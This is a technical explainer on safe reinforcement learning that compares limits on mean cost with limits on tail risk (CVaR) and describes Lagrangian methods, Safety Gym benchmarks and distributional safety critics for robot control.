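# Worst-case rather than expected safety in reinforcement learning: safety critics that control risk

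## How does a reinforcement learning agent learn under a safety limit?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe behaviour, and sets a limit on it. Most methods apply this limit to the average cost. An agent can meet such a limit and still far exceed it in some episodes, so other methods limit the average cost of the worst outcomes instead, which is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Many of these CVaR methods rely on a safety critic, a learned function that predicts future cost from the agent's current situation and its next action.

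### A robot among hazard zones

For example, a small wheeled robot might have to drive across a flat floor to a goal, with several circular hazard zones in the way. At each time step, the robot's sensors supply a *state*, which consists of its speed, its heading, and its distances to the goal and the zones. The robot then takes an *action*, here a command to its motors. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability in each state. After every action, the environment returns a *reward*, for example for progress towards the goal, and a *cost*, which is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone and 0 otherwise.

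An *episode* is one run from start to time limit. Its *return* is the sum of its rewards, and its *episode cost* is the sum of its costs. A robot that spends 40 of its 1,000 steps inside hazard zones has an episode cost of 40.

Learning algorithms rarely use these plain sums. They multiply a reward or cost that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) explain in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that discounting makes long problems tractable because the agent can then learn a single value function instead of one for every time step.

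A *value function* gives the expected discounted sum from a given state and action onwards, if the agent follows its policy from then on. Write $Q^r(s,a)$ for the value function of reward and $Q^c(s,a)$ for that of cost. The actual sum of future costs is random, since both the policy and the world have some randomness in them; this random sum is the *cost-to-go*, and $Q^c$ is its mean. The *Bellman equation* ties the value at one step to the value at the next:

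$$Q^c(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^c(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. Suppose the robot is about to spend four steps crossing a zone and won't enter another. Its discounted cost-to-go is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 = 3.94. One step later it is 2.97, and 1 + 0.99 × 2.97 = 3.94, as the equation requires. The equation lets a network learn from single steps, without waiting for the episode to end. Training pushes the network's prediction for (s, a) towards the cost just observed plus the discounted prediction for (s′, a′).

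### Actors, critics and SAC

An *actor-critic* algorithm trains two kinds of network side by side. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function. Training alternates between improving the critic's estimate of the current policy's value and shifting the policy towards actions to which the critic assigns high values.

These algorithms differ in what data they can use. An *on-policy* algorithm needs fresh experience from the current policy for nearly every update. An *off-policy* algorithm keeps old experience in a *replay buffer*, a store of single steps (state, action, reward, cost, next state), and repeatedly draws random batches from it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with neither a replay buffer nor a model of its environment must keep running into unsafe events to learn about them.

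Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the off-policy algorithm on which much of the work on safety critics builds. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Soft Actor-Critic* with the aim of succeeding at the task while acting as randomly as possible. The measure of randomness is the policy's *entropy*, and SAC adds it to the reward as a bonus:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a_t) + \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\right]$$

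The weight β sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. The bonus keeps the policy exploring, and where two routes to the goal are equally good it keeps both in play. The actor's loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, follows directly:

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\beta \log \pi(a|s) - Q^r(s,a)\right]$$

*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account of SAC, which trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their two predictions because a single critic tends to overestimate. SAC computes the Bellman target with a slowly moving copy of the critic's weights, which steadies training. It also adjusts β automatically, raising it when the policy's entropy is below a minimum set by the designer and lowering it when the entropy is above that minimum. With these changes, a four-legged robot, the Minitaur,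 learned to walk from about two hours of real-world experience. The same kind of rule that adjusts β can also enforce a safety limit.

Two on-policy families also appear throughout this literature.

*Trust-region* methods, which began with *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015), look for the best policy within a small distance of the old one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO, 2017) applies this to safety by adding an approximate limit on expected cost to each step.

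Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), uses the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Its objective clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1, so a large policy change in a single update brings no extra gain in the objective.

### Why cost is separate from reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for every step in a hazard zone would be simpler, since an ordinary algorithm could then be used, but the right penalty is hard to choose. Suppose a robot loses 0.8 of reward by driving around a zone and needs four steps to drive through it. Ignoring discounting, the robot earns more by driving through unless the penalty is at least 0.2 per step. The threshold is different in a room with a longer detour. The designer doesn't know these thresholds beforehand, and the formula doesn't include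 the limit the designer wanted, perhaps no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode.

Ray and colleagues argue for setting a limit on cost rather than a fixed penalty. No one can work out which penalty will meet a safety requirement, or check the choice, before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large may leave the agent unable to learn anything. Even if the final policy is fine, a fixed penalty does nothing to keep the agent within its limit during training. They add that safety requirements have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and a limit reflects this while a penalty does not.

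Ray and colleagues consider the fair objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, because somebody still has to write the cost function, and a wrong cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a wrong reward does. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that a list of prohibitions should transfer between tasks better than a goal does, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. Neither reply removes the objection, and everything that follows assumes that the cost function is given and correct.

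The standard formalism for a separate limit is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function, a cost function and a budget d. With $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy π and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected episode cost, the problem is:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

### Turning the limit into an adjustable penalty

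Gradient methods handle an objective more easily than a limit. *Lagrangian relaxation* converts one into the other by means of a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a nonnegative weight on cost:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$$

The inner minimum for a fixed policy shows why this is the same problem. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and increasing λ drives the whole expression towards minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and equals the plain return. The outer maximum therefore never picks a policy that breaks the limit.

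In practice the algorithm alternates small steps: the policy moves to increase the expression and λ moves to decrease it. The derivative with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so the step for the multiplier, with learning rate η, is:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\right)$$

The multiplier is a penalty per unit of cost. The algorithm raises it when average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, and so searches for the value that the designer could not choose.

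The robot in the earlier example loses 0.8 of reward if it takes the detour. With a budget of 25, an average episode cost of 40, η = 0.01 and λ starting at zero, the first update raises λ to 0.15. The four-step crossing then carries a penalty of 0.6, and the robot still drives through. The second update raises λ to 0.30 and the penalty to 1.2, and the robot learns to drive round. Average cost then drops, perhaps to 15, and λ falls by 0.10 per update. After two more updates λ is 0.10, below the threshold of 0.2, so crossing again gives more reward than the detour, even after the penalty.

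Real training runs show these swings. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 safe learning algorithms and found that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) oscillated more around the budget than CPO did. A high learning rate for the multiplier made the swings worse, while a low one slowed convergence. A high starting value for the multiplier makes early exploration safer but can interfere with the task. Replacing the simple update with a PID controller, a standard feedback device in control engineering that also reacts to the trend and accumulated sum of the error, reduced the time spent far over budget.

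So the Lagrangian method offers weaker assurance than its derivation suggests. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy can break its limit while the multiplier is still adapting. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that when the policy and critic are neural networks, the method does not guarantee that even the final policy meets the limit on the mean.

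### SAC with a safety critic

The combination of SAC with a Lagrange multiplier comes from robotics. Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* to train the Minitaur robot on a laboratory floor, where each fall risked damage and each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole episode. They limited the robot's tilt to 15 degrees of pitch and 30 of roll, and trained a second critic for this safety term alongside the reward critic. In two of three runs on flat ground, the robot learned to walk forwards and backwards with no human intervention. The third run needed two manual resets, whereas earlier work had needed hundreds. The constraint was only partly responsible, because the system also switched between walking directions to keep the robot inside its training area, which removed the need for many manual resets.

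The limit that Ha and colleagues set applied to each time step. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, restate the method for a budget on long-term cost, and this version is what the literature usually means by *SAC-Lagrangian*. It has a reward critic $Q^r$, as in SAC, and an expected-cost safety critic $Q^c$, which learns from the Bellman equation given earlier. The actor's loss gains one term:

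$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\beta \log \pi(a|s) - Q^r(s,a) + \lambda\,Q^c(s,a)\right]$$

The states come from the replay buffer and the actions from the current policy. Making this loss small means favouring actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, at an exchange rate of λ. The multiplier has a loss of its own:

$$J(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\,(d - Q^c(s,a))\right]$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to λ is d − Q^c, the cost budget minus the predicted cost. Gradient descent therefore raises λ when the predicted cost is above the budget and lowers it when the predicted cost is below. Yang and colleagues keep λ positive by computing it as the softplus, log(exp(x) + 1), of an unrestricted parameter x.

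In each training cycle, the robot takes a step, and the algorithm stores the state, action, reward, cost and next state in the buffer. It then draws a batch of stored steps and uses them to update the reward critics and the safety critic towards their Bellman targets, then the actor, then β and λ. Finally, it moves the slow copies of the critics a little towards the current ones.

The safety critic predicts a discounted cost-to-go, but the designer's budget limits the undiscounted cost of an episode, so d in the multiplier's loss has to be the discounted equivalent of that budget. If cost arrives evenly, a budget of 25 over 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, and at γ = 0.99 the discounted sum is only about 2.5. When cost arrives in bursts, as it does for a robot that occasionally crosses a zone, this conversion is only approximate.

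SAC-Lagrangian is also the direct ancestor of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), which swaps the expected-cost critic for one that predicts a distribution.

### The test beds: Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

Researchers compare nearly all of these methods on the same simulated tasks. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, released in November 2019, simulates the running example. Its robots are Point (which turns and drives on a plane), Car (two driven wheels) and Doggo (four legs). The robot must drive to a series of target positions in the Goal task, press the highlighted button in Button, and move a box to a target in Push. Around it are hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. A level from 0 to 2 sets how many of these there are, so *PointGoal1* means the Point robot on the Goal task at medium density. The layout changes randomly with every episode, so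 an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

By default, the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 for any other. Ray and colleagues ran their experiments with episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, which amounts to an unsafe interaction in 2.5% of steps. Tetteh and Fleming still used the same episode length and budget in 2026.

The first results, averaged over all 18 environments with constraints, appear below. Excess cost is the amount by which average episode cost exceeds the budget. Both return and excess cost are relative to unconstrained PPO.

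| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget on average but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but exceeded the budget on almost every task, contrary to the results in its original paper. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors on harder tasks. With the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of zero. These are early baselines with hand-tuned settings and three random seeds per environment, so they don't show the best that each algorithm can do.

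Safety Gym relied on a software link to its physics simulator that lost support after 2021. Its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, connects to the simulator directly. It keeps the navigation tasks and adds new robots and a second family of tasks, velocity-limited locomotion. In these tasks, a simulated body such as HalfCheetah, Hopper or Ant receives a reward for running fast and a cost of 1 for each step on which its speed exceeds a threshold.

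Results differ between the two families of tasks. On HalfCheetah, PPO without a constraint reached a return of 7,014 with an average episode cost of 933, so it was speeding almost all the time. PPO-Lagrangian reduced the cost to zero and still reached a return of 3,025. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian cut PPO's return by more than half, from 26.3 to 12.5, and its average cost of 37.6 was still over the limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian did better there, with a return of 19.0 and a cost of 22.9. Ji and colleagues link the wider spread of results in navigation to the randomness of its tasks. All of these costs are averages over evaluation episodes.

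## Why is a limit on average cost not enough, and what should replace it?

Suppose a policy has an episode cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, so it easily meets the usual limit with a budget of 25. Yet the worst tenth of its episodes averages 100, four times the budget. Tetteh and Fleming use this example to show how little we can learn from the mean about the episodes that do harm. A policy that costs exactly 10 in every episode has the same mean, and so produces the same update of the Lagrange multiplier.

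Training can even push an agent towards the erratic policy. Yang and colleagues point out that if two policies both meet a limit on mean cost, the algorithm selects the one with the higher return, however widely its costs vary. If the dangerous route has a higher return, the agent will take it as often as the limit allows. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) ask in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* whether a passenger in a self-driving car would be happy to hear that the car does not crash on average.

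### A two-step example

Yang and colleagues make the argument with a problem whose episodes have two steps. At each step the agent either moves, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stays, for a reward and cost of 0. The budget is 1.95. The episode cost can only be 0, 1 or 2, so an episode exceeds the budget exactly when the agent moves twice.

By their calculation, a Lagrangian method settles near a policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step. Its mean cost is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is within the budget of 1.95. But the agent moves twice with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so about four episodes in five exceed the budget. A policy that used the whole budget would exceed it even more often, because a mean cost of 1.95 requires two moves in at least 95% of episodes.

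Now suppose the designer applies the limit of 1.95 to the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Let q be the probability that the agent moves twice. If q is 0.1 or more, every episode in the worst tenth costs 2, and the policy violates the limit. If q is smaller, a fraction 10q of the worst tenth costs 2 and the rest costs 1, provided that the agent moves in at least a tenth of all episodes. The average is then 2 × 10q + (1 − 10q) = 1 + 10q, which is within the limit when q is at most 0.095.

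A policy with one fixed probability of moving must keep that probability at or below about 0.31, the square root of 0.095, which limits its average return to 0.62. A policy that can treat the two steps differently can always move at the first step and move with probability 0.095 at the second. Its average return is then 1.095, the highest possible within the limit.

The example is somewhat contrived. Reward and cost are equal at every step, so any cut in cost reduces reward by the same amount, and an episode that breaks the budget exceeds it by only 0.05. The example shows how often a policy can exceed a budget that it meets on average, while the policy with ten episodes at 100 shows by how much.

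Avoiding high-damage episodes doesn't always reduce reward, either. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can go left any number of times, gaining one unit of reward and incurring one unit of damage each time. Once it goes right, it gets no more of either. Under a limit of 5 on mean damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every turn, so its damage and return both average 5. But a third of its episodes exceed 5 units of damage, and the worst tenth average about 17.6. A policy that counts its moves and goes left exactly five times has the same average return, with damage of 5 in every episode. A limit on mean damage gives the agent no reason to prefer this second policy.

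### Limits between the mean and the maximum

Write C for the episode cost. A *chance constraint* limits how often C exceeds the budget:

$$P(C > d) \le \alpha$$

*Value at risk* (VaR) expresses the same idea as a cost level. It is the lowest level that C exceeds with probability at most α:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \alpha\}$$

A limit of d on VaR is therefore the same as the chance constraint, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*. Neither depends on how far costs exceed d in the worst episodes. The policy with 90 episodes at 0 and 10 at 100 has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.1, because its cost exceeds 0 in exactly a tenth of episodes, and the VaR would still be 0 if the ten bad episodes cost a million each. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers. The first has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second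 has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.3 the VaR is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimised VaR would choose the second.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) averages over the whole tail:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the u-quantile of the cost, the level below which a fraction u of episodes falls. With 100 recorded episodes and α = 0.1, the result is the average of the ten highest costs. At α = 1 it is the mean of all the costs, and as α approaches zero it approaches the highest possible cost.

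Yang and colleagues, like many others, use a shorter formula that defines CVaR as the expected cost given that C is at least its VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions, such as the Gaussian they assume, but can be badly wrong when many episodes have the same cost. In the opening example, the VaR is 0 and every episode costs at least 0, so the shorter formula averages over every episode and gives 10 instead of 100. The integral above is correct for such distributions too, which Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) treat in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

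An equivalent form comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{w}\left\{ w + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-w,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

The formula takes a threshold w and adds 1/α times the mean excess cost over w. For example, the best two-step policy costs 2 with probability 0.095 and 1 otherwise. At w = 0 the bracket is 10 × 1.095 = 10.95, at w = 1 it is 1 + 10 × 0.095 = 1.95, and at w = 2 it is 2. The minimum, 1.95, is the CVaR, and it occurs at w = 1, which is the VaR. An algorithm can therefore search for w and the policy together, using only ordinary averages, without knowing in advance where the tail begins.

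An *almost-sure* limit requires C ≤ d with probability 1. It amounts to a limit on the true maximum, leaving aside outcomes of probability zero. The two-step problem shows what each kind of limit permits when the budget is 1.95:

| Limit | Highest average return | Probability of breaking the budget at that return |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.95 | at least 0.95 |
| Chance constraint (VaR), α = 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
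| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.095 | 0.095 |
| Almost-sure (maximum) | 1.00 | 0 |

For the same d and α, a policy that meets the almost-sure limit also meets the CVaR limit, and a policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets both the chance constraint and the limit on the mean. Neither of the last two implies the other. If the ten bad episodes in the opening example each had a cost of 300, the mean would be 30, which is over the budget of 25, but the policy would still satisfy the chance constraint at α = 0.1. The two-step policy that moves with probability 0.9 meets the limit on the mean but violates the chance constraint.

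Limits on average cost are still the most common. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common kinds of limit, and about half of the algorithms it lists limit the expected sum of costs. None of the seven is a limit on CVaR.

"Worst case" has two meanings in this literature. Majumdar and Pavone use it for the true maximum, and warn that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. In the title of *WCSAC*, and in most of the work that followed it, it means a tail average. Tetteh and Fleming use the more exact term *tail-safe* for a policy whose CVaR at α = 0.1, measured over complete episodes, is within the budget. Suppose that, out of 100 episodes, nine of the ten worst have a cost of 10 and the other has a cost of 160. Those ten average 25, so the policy is tail-safe at a budget of 25, although one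 episode cost more than six times that.

### Why CVaR and not another measure of the tail?

Part of the answer comes from finance, where a measure of risk is called *coherent* if it satisfies four conditions. Majumdar and Pavone explain these conditions by imagining an agency that certifies robots. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it might cause, and the measure of risk determines the amount.

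- **Monotonicity:** if one robot costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its deposit must be at least as large.
- **Translation invariance:** a fixed extra fee raises the deposit by exactly that fee.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling every cost doubles the deposit.
- **Subadditivity:** the deposit for two robots together is no more than the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR breaks the last condition. Suppose each of two independent robots has an 8% chance of an accident with a cost of 100, and a cost of 0 otherwise. At α = 0.1, each robot has a VaR of 0. The chance of at least one accident is about 15%, so the VaR of the pair is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each robot and about 106 for the pair, which is less than the two robots' total of 160.

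Adding the variance to the mean, a common way to penalise spread in robotics, breaks monotonicity. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller with four equally likely costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one with costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with 3.44 for the second, so a robot using this measure would choose the second.

VaR and mean-plus-variance are not coherent, but the mean and the maximum are, so coherence alone is not a reason to choose CVaR over the mean. Majumdar and Pavone add two further conditions. If two costs always rise and fall together, the risk of their sum must equal the sum of their risks, and two costs with the same distribution must have the same risk. Any measure that satisfies all six conditions is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels of α. CVaR is therefore the natural building block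 for any measure between the mean and the maximum, but the designer must still choose α. In 2014, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk.

The argument applies to robots, but less strongly. Majumdar and Pavone start from costs in money, while Safety Gym measures cost by counting time steps. A tail average over such counts assumes that 100 steps in a hazard zone are 100 times as bad as one. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that subadditivity means much in low-level control, where the parts of a cost, such as a humanoid's tilt and the direction of its gaze, do not belong to tasks the robot could perform separately.

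### CVaR as a mean under altered probabilities

CVaR is also the highest mean that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes within a limit:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \max_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}[\xi\,C] \quad \text{with} \quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha}, \quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1$$

The weight ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. According to *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), the probability of any outcome can rise by a factor of at most 1/α, and the probabilities must still add up to one.

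In the opening example, bad episodes have probability 0.1. At α = 0.5 the adversary can double this to 0.2, which raises the mean to 20, still within the budget of 25. At α = 0.4 it can raise the probability to 0.25, and the mean is exactly 25. At α = 0.1 it can make every episode bad. The policy therefore meets a CVaR limit as long as α is at least 0.4, which amounts to assuming that the chance of a bad episode has been underestimated by a factor of at most 2.5.

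A second reason to limit CVaR, besides dislike of rare disasters, is that the model may be wrong. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proved that the CVaR of the discounted cost in a Markov decision process equals the expected cost under the worst errors in its transition probabilities, within an error budget. The errors multiply along an episode, and their product may not exceed 1/α. At α = 0.1, for example, the limit is 10, so errors could double the chance of an unlucky transition at three steps (2 × 2 × 2 = 8) but not at four. A designer who trains in an imperfect simulator thus gets some protection against its mistakes, but only for events that the simulator can produce, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

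### Could a lower budget for the mean do the same job?

A designer who worries about the tail could keep the ordinary method and lower the budget. When cost is never negative, this works. The worst fraction α of episodes contributes α × CVaR to the mean, and the remaining episodes cannot contribute less than zero, so:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\alpha}$$

Limiting the mean cost to αd guarantees a CVaR of at most d. With d = 25 and α = 0.1, that limit is 2.5. This approach needs no new critic, and Tetteh and Fleming obtained tail-safe policies with good returns on two locomotion tasks by training Lagrangian methods with lower budgets.

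However, the guarantee can be much stricter than necessary. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when the worst tenth of episodes contains all the cost. A policy that costs 20 in every episode is tail-safe at a budget of 25, but its mean cost is eight times the lowered budget of 2.5. In the two-step problem, the lowered budget of 0.195 caps the average return at 0.195, while the CVaR limit allows 1.095.

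*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) analyses the same trade-off for a chance constraint, which requires the agent to avoid unsafe states for a whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to δ is enough to ensure this, because the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them. However, that limit is stricter than the chance constraint. A robot that spends 40 steps in a hazard zone in 5% of episodes, and none in the rest, satisfies the chance constraint at δ = 0.1, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 2, twenty times the limit.

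Chen and colleagues also bound the reward lost by using the stricter limit. For long episodes, the loss is at most about λδ, where λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier of the stricter problem and measures how hard its limit is to meet. The bound assumes that the policy network can represent any policy. The loss is small when the limit is easy to meet, and at δ = 0 the two problems are identical. Limits on the mean and on CVaR are also equivalent when the budget is zero and cost is never negative, because a mean of zero then implies that every episode has zero cost, except with probability zero. Lowering the mean budget is therefore a reasonable substitute for limiting CVaR when the designer will tolerate almost no cost, but a poor one when moderate costs in every episode are acceptable and only large ones are not.

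A designer could also keep using the average but reshape the cost. For example, the designer might increase the cost of each step the longer the robot stays in a zone, so that long stays weigh more heavily in the average. Majumdar and Pavone call this "cost function hacking" and warn that careless shaping can make a robot behave irrationally. The designer also has to guess at penalties again, which a separate cost limit was meant to avoid.

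### When cost is a single failure

A limit on the mean is sometimes enough. Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot crashes at any point in the episode and 0 otherwise. The mean cost is then the probability of a crash, and a budget of 0.01 limits crashes to one episode in a hundred. CVaR adds nothing here. When the crash probability p is below α, the CVaR is p/α, so a limit on the CVaR is equivalent to a limit on the mean that is α times as large.

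Any chance constraint fits this pattern, with a cost of 1 for each episode that breaks the budget. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) build their method on a limit on the mean of some function of the whole episode, which covers both cumulative costs and chance constraints. They stress that a chance constraint is still not equivalent to a limit on mean cumulative cost. The cost of 1 has to apply once to the whole episode, whereas the usual cost adds up step by step.

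When any collision is equally unacceptable, a failure indicator with a limit on its mean is therefore the right choice. Majumdar and Pavone likewise consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events. Chance constraints are unsuitable when severity varies. With an indicator for exceeding a budget of 25, an episode cost of 26 counts the same as one of 900, so an agent that has already exceeded the budget has no reason to be careful for the rest of the episode.

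A failure indicator is also a poor signal to learn from. Tangri and Calliess show that when the failure probability p is estimated from N episodes, the relative variance of the estimate (its variance divided by p²) scales as 1/(pN). With p = 0.01 and 1,000 episodes, the agent sees about ten failures, and the typical error is about 30% of the true value. For the same number of episodes, this percentage grows as the policy becomes safer.

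### The price of a tail limit

CVaR has a milder version of the same problem. Tangri and Calliess find that the relative variance of a CVaR constraint estimated from N episodes is proportional to 1/(αN), because only the worst fraction α of episodes enters the estimate. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore requires about ten times as many episodes for the same accuracy. Their analysis covers estimates from complete episodes without a critic, but the noise also grew as α shrank when they used a critic on a small grid task.

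The mean is also much easier to optimise. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of expected cost partly to its having the same structure as expected return. With equal discount factors, the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of the two values, so Lagrangian methods can reuse the tools and much of the theory of ordinary reinforcement learning. CVaR is not additive in this way. If each of two independent steps has a 10% chance of a cost of 10, each has a CVaR of 10 at α = 0.1, but the CVaR of their sum is 11, not 20. The usual Bellman optimality equations therefore fail for CVaR, as *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains.

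Chow and colleagues restored a Bellman equation by adding a second state variable, the level of α that applies from the current step on, which changes with every transition. Their algorithm found near-optimal paths on a grid with thousands of states. But because the new variable is continuous, they had to interpolate between a set of chosen levels even for this modest problem.

These difficulties make tail limits harder to use, but they don't make the mean a better measure of safety. Whether a tail limit is worth the difficulty depends on the kind of harm. If costs add up over thousands of episodes, like wear on a fleet of delivery robots, the total depends on the mean, so the mean is the right thing to limit. Majumdar and Pavone accept expected cost when the designer knows the distribution has no long tail. If a single bad episode can injure someone or destroy the robot, low costs in other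 episodes don't make up for it, and a limit on the tail is better even if it loses some reward.

Most methods with a safety critic avoid the second state variable by applying CVaR to the predicted cost-to-go from each state. This differs from the CVaR of the episode cost.

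## How can a critic learn the tail of future cost?

CVaR has no simple Bellman equation, but the whole probability distribution of future cost does. A *distributional safety critic* learns this distribution for each state and action, and the algorithm computes CVaR from it. Some of these critics assume a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and learn only its mean and variance. Others assume no shape and learn many points along the distribution.

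### A Bellman equation for whole distributions

Write $Z^c(s,a)$ for the random cost-to-go whose mean is $Q^c(s,a)$. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, stated the equation for rewards. For costs it reads:

$$Z^c(s,a) \overset{D}{=} c(s,a) + \gamma\, Z^c(s',a')$$

The D means that both sides have the same distribution. This equation keeps the outcomes from different next states separate instead of averaging them, as the ordinary Bellman equation does. We compute the left side by taking the distribution at each possible next state, multiplying every outcome by γ, adding the current cost, and mixing the results, weighted by the probability of each next state.

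Suppose the robot is about to drive through a narrow gap between two hazard zones. Nine times in ten it gets through and incurs no further cost. One time in ten it gets stuck in a zone for good, which at γ = 0.99 has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If we ignore the discount for the one step before the gap, an ordinary safety critic learns the expected cost of 10, which never actually occurs. A distributional critic can learn that the cost is 0 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100.

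Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, repeated updates of this kind converge to the true distributions from any starting guess. Each update multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. They measure error with the *Wasserstein distance*, which compares the lowest outcome of one distribution with the lowest of the other, the median with the median, and so on through the ranks. The proof does not work for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or for an agent that switches to the best-looking action after every update. Because an actor-critic algorithm changes its policy throughout training, the result is only a partial assurance.

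The distribution describes *aleatoric* uncertainty, the randomness in outcomes that remains however much data the agent has. It leaves out *epistemic* uncertainty, the critic's error from limited data. If the training data include few examples of the robot near a moving obstacle, the critic may wrongly predict a narrow range of low costs there.

### The Gaussian critic

*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov, 2019) combined a Gaussian critic with CVaR to train simulated cars to turn left across traffic and to merge onto a highway. Instead of using a separate cost, it gave a reward of −50 for a collision and trained the policy to maximise the average of its worst returns. The researchers had first tried much larger collision penalties, such as −1,000, but the cars then often didn't attempt the manoeuvre at all. The policy and the critic both take the CVaR level α as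 an input, and each training episode uses a random value of α, so one policy can drive more cautiously or more boldly depending on the α it is given. At lower α the cars collided less and took longer.

Yang and colleagues applied the same critic to a separate cost in WCSAC. One network learns the mean $Q^c$ from the ordinary Bellman equation. A second network learns the variance $V^c$, which has a recursion of its own:

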